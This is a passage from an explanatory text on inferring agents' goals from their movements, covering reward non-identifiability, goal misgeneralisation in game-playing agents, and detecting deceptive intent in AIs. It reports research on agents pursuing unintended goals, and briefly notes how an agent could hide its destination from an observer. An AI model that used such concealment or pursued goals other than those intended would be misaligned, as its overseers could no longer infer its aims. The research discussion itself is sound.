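Some papers learn hierarchical policies for purposes other than inferring goals. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) learns two-level policies from recordings to reproduce the behaviour, and allows an agent's hidden state to change during a task. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches for the set of options, and the policy for choosing among them, most likely to have produced a recorded trajectory. This is close to learning an AHMM, but the purpose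 is to reuse the skills in new tasks. *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* also learns an upper-level policy, which selects goals for the agent itself to pursue.

Other projects infer intentions but don't learn a hierarchy of policies. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) learns several reward functions from demonstrations and infers which one the agent was following at each step. It can represent a change of purpose, but its intentions aren't nested. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, track nested intentions so that a robot can help a person assemble parts. The designers specify the tree of intentions and the probability that the person keeps the current one. Each intention has only one parent, so two higher-level intentions can't share a lower-level one. In Zhang and colleagues' recogniser,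 the layers come from a handwritten task network.

*I See What You Want* (November 2026) probably comes closest to learned recognition at two levels. It trains a model to recognise both the current action of a robot that a person is operating remotely, such as picking up an apple, and the wider mission, such as putting the apple in a basket. The training data contain 13,653 labelled actions and 9,702 missions. But the model predicts both labels directly from video and a record of completed actions. It has no policy for the mission that selects policies for the actions, so an observer can't use it to calculate how probable a sequence of movements is under each mission.

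## Different goals that produce the same movement

A recogniser can distinguish two goals only if they make different movements likely, whether its probabilities come from handwritten tables, a route planner or recorded walks. If the observed trajectory is equally probable under both goals, the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds.

Two hypotheses are non-identifiable when every trajectory the observer could see is as likely under one as under the other, so no amount of such data can show which is true. Suppose that one in a thousand visitors to a server room has come to steal a disk, and that thieves walk there exactly as technicians do. After following a visitor to the door, the observer should still put the probability of theft at one in a thousand, and better cameras would not change this.

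Two goals can also have equal likelihoods because of how the model is built, rather than because people pursuing them actually move the same way. At Curtin, the exit probability stayed flat for two minutes because the model assigned the same laboratory policy to people heading for either exit.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

Different goals often produce the same movement at first because the routes to them start out the same. Suppose two people enter a lift, one going to the library on the third floor and the other to the canteen on the fourth. An observer can't tell who is going where until the lift stops and a camera upstairs shows who gets out. An agent that wants to hide its destination can stay on the shared part of the route for longer. Adding a wall in the right place can make the routes diverge sooner.

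The server room is a harder case because one route serves two purposes, and even watching to the end doesn't reveal which one applies. Observers may then attribute a purpose that the agent doesn't have. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched artificial agents learning a task, and some inferred that an agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety.

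The person's actual goal may also be missing from the observer's list. Suppose an observer considers two exits, A and B, equally likely, but the person is walking to a new vending machine near B. The path so far has a probability of 0.01 for someone going to A, 0.2 for someone going to B and 0.9 for someone going to the machine. The observer therefore gives exit B a probability of 95 per cent. If the list had included the machine with a prior of 0.2, leaving 0.4 for each exit, the machine would have had a probability of 68 per cent and exit B only 30 per cent.

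This limitation is still common. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a neural network that infers an agent's desires, beliefs and current goal, but only from predefined sets. An observer can add a catch-all hypothesis, such as Liao and colleagues' untrained model. This doesn't help when the missing goal lies on the way to a listed one, because the walk looks like a walk to the listed goal until the person stops.

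An observer may identify the right policy without knowing whether it succeeded. Bui and colleagues point out that a policy may end because the person reached the goal or because the attempt failed. They compare this with Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 account of intention, in which an intention can end without the person achieving it. The AHMM treats both outcomes as destination states, which differ only in how often the policy ends there.

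For example, someone may walk up to a printer, stand there briefly and leave. If they got their pages, they are probably starting a new errand, but if the printer was jammed, they may be looking for another printer. An observer could tell these cases apart if the model's state included the printer's condition and a sensor reported it, but a track of positions doesn't include that information.

Bui and colleagues expect people to reach their intended destination more often than a random wrong one, so the place where people most often end up is a reasonable guess at their goal. It is a bad guess when people usually fail. For example, a driver who tries the car park by the entrance every morning, and nearly always finds it full, will usually end up in the overflow car park, which would then be mistaken for the goal.

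### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Inverse planning adds costs or rewards to the model, but that may not be enough to determine what a person wants. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much an observer can learn about a reward from different sources of data. They treat each source as a function f that turns a reward function R into data, such as the policy of someone who plans perfectly for that reward. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the observer can't use the data to tell the two rewards apart. All possible rewards therefore fall into groups that produce the same data, and even with unlimited data, the observer can only identify the right group.

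These groups are especially large for an agent that always acts optimally. An employee who always leaves by the north door might value it at 10 points and the west door at either 9 or 0. If the employee sometimes makes mistakes, the observer can estimate the gap between the two values from how often the employee uses the west door. Under the exponential choice rule with β at 1, the employee would choose the north door 73 per cent of the time if the gap were 1 point, and more than 99.99 per cent if it were 10.

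Skalse and colleagues prove that two ambiguities remain even for an agent that follows this rule. One is called potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s′ is the state that follows action a, γ is the discount applied to rewards for each step of delay, and Φ is almost any function of the state. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 in a courtyard and zero elsewhere. The person then gains 9 extra points for stepping into the courtyard, loses 1 for each step taken inside it and loses 10 for stepping out. Someone who enters, takes one step inside and leaves gets

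9 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10 = 0.

The total is zero however long the visit lasts, so the new reward favours the same routes as the old one. An observer can't tell from the routes whether the person loves entering the courtyard and hates leaving it. Since potential shaping never changes which routes are best, even in a different building, an observer who only wants to predict movement can ignore it.

Ambiguity about actions with uncertain results is more serious. Suppose a door sticks half the time. One person gains 10 points from getting through and nothing if it sticks, while another gains 5 points just from trying the handle. An attempt is worth 5 points on average to both, so they behave alike. If someone repairs the door so that it always opens, an attempt becomes worth 10 points to the first person but still 5 to the second, and they may then take different routes.

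Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the chances of different outcomes change, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply almost anything about the new behaviour. The proof relies on letting the reward depend on where an action leads, as in the door example.

All these results assume unlimited data and an observer who knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely perfectly optimal and rarely follow the exponential rule exactly. Even if they did follow it, an observer who didn't know β couldn't distinguish a gap of 1 point from a gap of half a point in someone with twice the β.

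### Goals and flaws in planning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who doesn't know how a person plans. It represents the person as a pair (p, R). The planner p turns the reward function R into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's policy π perfectly and has to find the pair that produced it.

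Any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. To prove this for a reward function R and a policy π, let p be a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. The table gives five pairs of planner and reward function that fit the behavior of the employee who walks to the canteen by way of the courtyard.

| What the employee wants | How the employee plans |
|---|---|
| To reach the canteen and see the courtyard | Well |
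| To reach the canteen in the fewest steps | Badly, by overlooking the shorter corridor |
| Nothing | By producing this policy whatever the reward |
| To take exactly the actions they do take | By picking the action with the highest immediate reward |
| The opposite of the first row | By doing the opposite of what a good planner would do |

The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue in three steps that this doesn't help:

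1. Given any pair that fits, a short extra piece of code can apply the planner to the reward and produce the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The third and fourth pairs in the table need only the policy and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as a pair can be.
3. The fifth pair differs from the first by two minus signs, so the two are about equally complex.

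A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who wants to reach the canteen and plans sensibly from someone who wants to avoid it and plans perversely. The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations take little code. A language with a single symbol for the sensible pair of goal and planner would favour that pair, but only because someone had built the answer into the language.

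Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible pairs are more complex than those in the third and fourth rows. In support, they cite the amount of detail needed to describe human biases, and disagreements between people and between cultures about what counts as rational.

The walks fit the fifth row perfectly, so an observer who rejects it, as anyone would, is relying on an assumption about people. The first two rows are a bigger practical problem because both are believable. The AHMM, which has no reward function, resembles the third row.

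### A coin that was always in the same place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem in agents trained to play simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Anyone watching would have thought the agent was trying to reach the coin.

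When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and skilfully reached the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but acts as if it has a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

After the coin was moved, the agent's behaviour still had at least two explanations, because it might have been moving right or heading for the end wall. To distinguish them, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so its behaviour and its internal estimates suggested different goals. "Move right" also doesn't fully describe the behaviour, because the agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would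 have.

Langosco and colleagues found similar results in other games:

- They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line was in the way.
- Another agent earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

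They also tested whether a trajectory could show that an agent was pursuing any goal. In a small grid, they compared how probable each trajectory was under a mixture of goal-seeking agents, one for every reachable square, and under a mixture of arbitrary policies. This gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that went to the goal's old location was goal-seeking, and 0.07 for one that got stuck. Movement can therefore be very good evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal, even when it is not the goal the designers rewarded.

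More varied training helped. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in only 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agents needed more variety, and they continued to rely on the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

### Artificial agents in 2025 and 2026

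The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the relocated coin as its example of goal misgeneralisation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one in other environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents in grid worlds were less likely to learn the wrong goal when training favoured levels on which they fell furthest short of the best possible score than when levels were chosen at random.

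Knowing an agent's goal isn't always enough to predict what it will do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the observer knows what an agent is trying to maximise, and that the agent chooses optimally and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it. In the paper's example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects their disease. The observer wants to predict what the system would choose for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

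Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models of the disease that fit all the observed data equally well but favour different treatments for the new patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the expected advantage of one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either choice. They also give an exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. This condition is more likely to hold if the new circumstances were already common in the observed data.

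A few odd steps can mislead an observer about an agent's goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key and reached the goal. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves were towards the key.

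An observer might conclude that the model had a second goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that it had learned an association between keys and progress in games, which interfered with the instruction. The trajectories don't show which description is better.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why such cases are harder than those involving animals. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and can then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) adds that methods based on behaviour and methods based on a model's internal states both assume that someone can list and specify the possible goals, so looking inside an agent doesn't solve the problem of a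 goal missing from the list.

### Setting new tasks

The coin experiments separated two goals by changing the environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) showed how much an observer could learn this way if they could set the tasks freely. It assumes that a person attaches a fixed private value, between −1 and 1, to being in each place. In each task, the person can stay where they are or go to a reference place worth zero. The observer adds a known bonus or penalty for staying and sees which the person chooses.

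Suppose being in the courtyard is worth 0.3 to an employee. With no charge, the employee stays, so the value must be above zero. The employee leaves when the charge is 0.5 and stays when it is 0.25, so after three tasks the observer knows that the value is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further task halves the range, which is about 0.002 wide after ten tasks in total.

Each demonstration shows what the person would do in every place, so the observer can run this search for all the places at once. The number of tasks needed is proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error, and doesn't depend on the number of places. The observer can't detect a constant added to the value of every place, but such a constant never affects behaviour.

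The guarantee disappears if the observer can't choose the tasks. Someone who watches the same task every day may never identify the person's values, though Amin and colleagues point out that copying the person is then good enough for that task. If the observer can change the bonuses but not the building, some values may stay hidden, because people can't reveal a preference between places they can't choose between. Some observers can't change the bonuses either. A security guard, for example, can't charge visitors for standing in a courtyard.

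Amin and colleagues also assume that the person behaves optimally in every task. Without an assumption like this, new environments may not help identify the goal. The perverse planner who wants to avoid the canteen would fit the employee's behaviour in every building, and so would the planner who ignores the reward.

Simple changes to the situation can still separate the believable explanations. If the office puts up a sign to the shorter corridor and the employee starts going that way, they probably hadn't known about the corridor. If they keep going round by the courtyard, they may enjoy the walk or just be used to it. A test usually separates only the explanations its designer thought of, as when the permeable wall separated "move right" from "go to the wall".

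### Assumptions about how people plan

People constantly infer one another's goals and often agree about what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few would be enough for an observer to infer the rest from data.

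The planners with limited lookahead described earlier contain assumptions of this kind. An observer can test them on people with known goals, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did. A good result supports using the same planner for similar people with similar goals, but it is weaker support for using it on a stranger who may want something else or plan differently when the stakes are higher.

The observer's assumption about how a person plans doesn't have to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give exact conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model of planning before the observer draws faulty conclusions about the reward. To use these conditions, the observer needs an independent estimate of how far the person departs from the model. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from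 Agent Trajectories* assumes that agents take nearly the shortest path to their goal, with some noise, and notes that strongly irrational or adversarial routes would break the link between intention and movement.

### Evidence other than movement

Asking people where they are going can distinguish between goals that produce the same movement, as in the example of the commuter on the wrong bus. Skalse and colleagues' results also show which questions would be most useful. In principle, unlimited comparisons between short stretches of a walk would determine the reward for every possible step, provided that mistakes in the answers follow the exponential rule.

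In the courtyard example, the observer could ask whether the person would rather take one step into the courtyard or one elsewhere. Comparing complete walks that start outside the courtyard wouldn't help, because the extra points from every visit add up to zero. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each can rule out rewards that the other can't. But most of the sources they studied have similar kinds of ambiguity when the environment stays the same.

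Researchers can also examine an artificial agent's internal states. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. This suggests that the model often had the right goal but an inaccurate map.

The evidence for this is only moderate. The reconstruction identified roughly 70 per cent of cells correctly, so some of the mistakes may have matched the map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall than the reconstructed one. Changing the internal activity at a single layer didn't change the model's choices, so the researchers could not establish that the map guided those choices.

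People can lie about their goals, but an observer can use a lie as evidence by comparing it with what the person does. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, the most convincing sign of deceptive intent is an action that contradicts what someone claims to believe. Suppose a visitor tells reception that they have never been in the building, then walks straight to the server room without looking at a sign. A technician could have taken the same route, but would have had less reason to claim they had never been there.
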